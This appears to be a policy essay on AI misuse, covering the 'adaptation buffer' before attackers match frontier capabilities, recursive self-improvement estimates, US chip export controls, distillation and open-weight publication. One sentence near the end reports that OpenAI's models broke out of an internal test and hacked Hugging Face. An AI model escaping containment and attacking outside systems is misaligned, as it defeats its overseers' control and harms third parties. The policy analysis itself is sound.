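When rivals use AI against each other, relative capability matters. If two countries' hackers search the same software for flaws, the country with the better model will usually find them first for as long as its lead lasts. The other country gains little from a model that would have won a year ago. Pilz and colleagues give lawsuits as another example, since a lawyer only has to argue better than the opponent.

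A gang that wants to shut down a hospital needs a model good enough for the attack, even if OpenAI has better ones. A delay only changes when the gang gets that model.

Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* bases its policy advice on this distinction. Governments can limit who reaches the frontier because getting there takes an enormous cluster of chips, but keeping everyone away from a fixed level of capability gets harder every year. She compares the second problem to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

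Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She shares their fear that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks trying to deny access indefinitely would fail and would require more and more surveillance.

### Using the time

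Toner would rather treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, and to plan how to recover from a large attack. They could also defend against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier, pointing out that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones.

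A simple model shows what a longer buffer buys. Suppose that defenders publish a fix as soon as a frontier model reveals a flaw, and that half of the remaining organisations install it every $h$ months. If attackers get an equally good model after $L$ months, the share of organisations still exposed is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

| Time for half of the remaining organisations to install the fix | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months | Exposed after 9 months |
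|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 59% |

Extending the buffer from four months to nine protects another 27% of organisations if half of those still exposed install the fix every three months. The remaining 13% would still include many hospitals that a criminal gang could attack. If half install it every month, the extension protects only another 6%, because nearly all of them were already safe. At the slowest rate it protects another 20%, but most organisations are still exposed when the attackers arrive. Helping slow organisations install fixes faster would do more for them than a few extra months.

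Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting them, so that defenders start earlier. She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

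The events of 2026 offer a partial test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in important software. A few months later, anyone could download Kimi K3. In the tests described earlier, K3 could sometimes take over a small, undefended company network, but it never exploited a browser flaw to run its own code. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed roughly as well on cyber tasks as the leading models had in the spring.

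The buffer therefore lasted only a few months for attacks on small, weakly defended companies, and longer for attacks on browsers. But browser makers needed the time less, because they can send fixes to most users automatically. A small company may have to replace old equipment, change how its staff log in and find someone who can do both. Early access for large software companies helps a small company only if their fixes reach its computers, and nobody has a good count of how often that happened.

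### When defenders have better models

Some people argue that the frontier is what matters even for fixed dangers, because defenders can use the best model against attackers who have an older one. Toner agrees that this can work to some extent. It works best for software, where a company can search its own code for flaws before publishing it. But someone still has to install the fixes and pay to run the model.

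Better models help defenders less when attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies which found that the balance between attack and defence varied greatly, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. Biology may also favour the attacker. A very good model might design a promising vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them. Most of the useful work, such as developing a vaccine that works against many kinds of flu, therefore has to happen before an attack.

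In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having this ability. If open-weight models catch up in biology as quickly as in other fields, this buffer may already have ended. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and should prepare early.

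### Could automated research make a short lead permanent?

All of this assumes that followers will keep matching the leaders after a delay, but Transformer argued in July 2026 that they might not. OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" later that year on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. If such systems improve AI, and the improved AI then does better research, a temporary compute advantage could become permanent.

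Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition is

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from using a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 converts efficiency into capability, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so $r$ is 1 and $u$ must exceed about 15%.

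Cunningham and colleagues estimate that $u$ has recently been only about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after its models had gained 16 points, which gives $\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.087$. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true value is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

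The conclusion is sensitive to $r$. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still triples, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimate for $u$. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would lower $r$ again. And if Claude only doubled productivity, $u$ would be about 4%, below the threshold in either case. These estimates are too rough to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

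There are other reasons to expect the process to stall. AI may speed up only some parts of research. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Testing new ideas also takes compute, sometimes a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029.

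A lead can grow even without self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 14 points a year, and the follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. If AI doubles the leader's pace, and doubles the follower's pace six months later, the lag is still six months but the gap grows to 14 points. If the follower's pace never doubles, the gap keeps growing by 14 points a year.

Followers will probably speed up somewhat, because ideas leak and followers can pay to use the leaders' models for their own research. Leaks narrow the lead, but they may also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which shared improvements can produce self-amplifying progress across many organisations, even if none could achieve it alone. If that happened, defenders would have less time to prepare for each new capability.

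A permanent lead would be decisive in a contest between states, but it wouldn't stop a small actor from crossing a fixed threshold, because that actor could still download older models and benefit from falling costs.

### Making chips harder to get

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre needs a licence if it provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule counts data centres together if they operate as one.

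The limit is roughly equal to 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At the productivity assumed earlier, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in five months but would need more than two years for K3's pretraining. The rule therefore makes it much harder to build a large new model abroad, but building smaller ones is still feasible.

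Followers may already be facing delays, according to anonymous sources. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship model could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its foreign computing. With a year between releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its average lag would grow by three months even if each release came as close to the frontier as before.

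Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leading lawmakers agreed in early December to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines.

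The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to install tracking software. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version of the bill gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and makes inspections optional.

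Critics mainly worry that controls push China to build its own industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to control satellite exports as strictly as missile exports. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

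Transformer accepts that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but argues that the years before China catches up are the ones that matter. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable later. Both sides could therefore be right about the effects and still disagree about whether the tradeoff is a good one. Toner told interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been little agreement on what the controls are for, which makes it hard to say whether they are working.

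The new rule may also be illegal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House has passed the bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

Chip controls work best against competitors at the frontier, where a developer always needs more computing power. They become steadily less effective at denying a fixed capability as costs fall, and they hardly affect someone who has copied a model, since eight chips are enough to run K3. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open-weight models spread, making systems harder to attack matters more than denying adversaries compute.

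### Making distillation more expensive

The US government could also punish companies that train on American models' answers without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to put such companies on the Entity List, which would restrict their trade with the United States. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not listed any company for this reason by mid-October. Moonshot might lose American customers if it were listed, but Transformer points out that nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation. The Straits Times also notes that distillation is generally legal, so the government would have to show that a particular campaign broke the law.

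The leaders' own defences seem to have done more so far. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that can expose a model's reasoning. The Business Times' sources say such measures slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, but that Moonshot then began distilling Google's and Meta's models. Defences at two companies lose much of their value if a third sells answers that are nearly as good, and they will lose more as better open-weight models become available to distil.

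### Guarding weights and counting compute

Protecting weights raises the cost of stealing them, from a few thousand dollars if the developer is careless to perhaps a billion if it meets RAND's highest security level. The United States leaves most of this protection to the companies. The November rule even removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, although the government had already stopped enforcing the regulation that contained it. The best objection to very strict security is that it slows a developer's own researchers while competitors keep working. Such security is also worth paying for only while no equally good model is available to download. Falling training costs shorten that period, but the protection matters most for the newest models.

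Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which training runs to examine, which makes it harder to build a dangerous model unnoticed. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is the main example in force. Such thresholds quickly become less useful as the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls. A threshold meant to catch every model at a fixed level of danger has to keep falling too, and soon covers small developers as well.

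Inspecting so many developers would be a huge task. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military action, even though enriched uranium gave inspectors a physical bottleneck to monitor. Compute is a bottleneck for the largest training runs, but it is becoming less of one for everything else.

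### Limiting the publication of weights

Small actors get most of their capability from models they download, so limits on publishing weights would affect them more than any other measure. The United States hasn't banned Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou, though it has restricted some government purchases. Dean Ball of OpenAI says the Trump administration now has "a de facto licensing regime" for frontier models. A proposed law, the Frontier Act, would let the government suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

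Lawfare criticises informal licensing because companies don't know the standards and because some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use only internally. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, which no rule about releases would have prevented.

Supporters of open weights have a strong case. Anyone can test a published model, study how it works inside and check its developer's claims, while outsiders can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows. Hospitals that run their own copy also gain privacy and independence from the developer. Universities and small software projects can adapt an open model for their own defence without asking a company in another country.

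Competition from open models also lowers prices and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, want the government to eliminate their open competitors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues the world would be more vulnerable if everyone depended on one model, because a single failure or attack could affect them all. Huang has a financial interest, since he also says free AI is good for chip sales, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

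Ball replies that the national security risks of publishing frontier weights are becoming too severe, unless researchers find a major new way to make such models safe. He says he dislikes this conclusion but considers it realistic. A developer can correct a mistake in a closed model but can't recall published weights. Pilz and colleagues mention a compromise that would allow scrutiny by giving independent researchers controlled access to a model without letting them pass it on. This wouldn't give hospitals their independence or do much for competition.

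For most models, the benefits of publication seem larger than the risks, especially when an equally capable model is already available. The risks are greatest for the first model to make some serious attack easy. Its developer could preserve most of the benefits by waiting to publish until defenders have prepared. But waiting works only if every developer at that level does it, and as training gets cheaper, more developers have to agree. If the attack is biological, defenders may need years, and by then several other developers will probably be able to train such a model.
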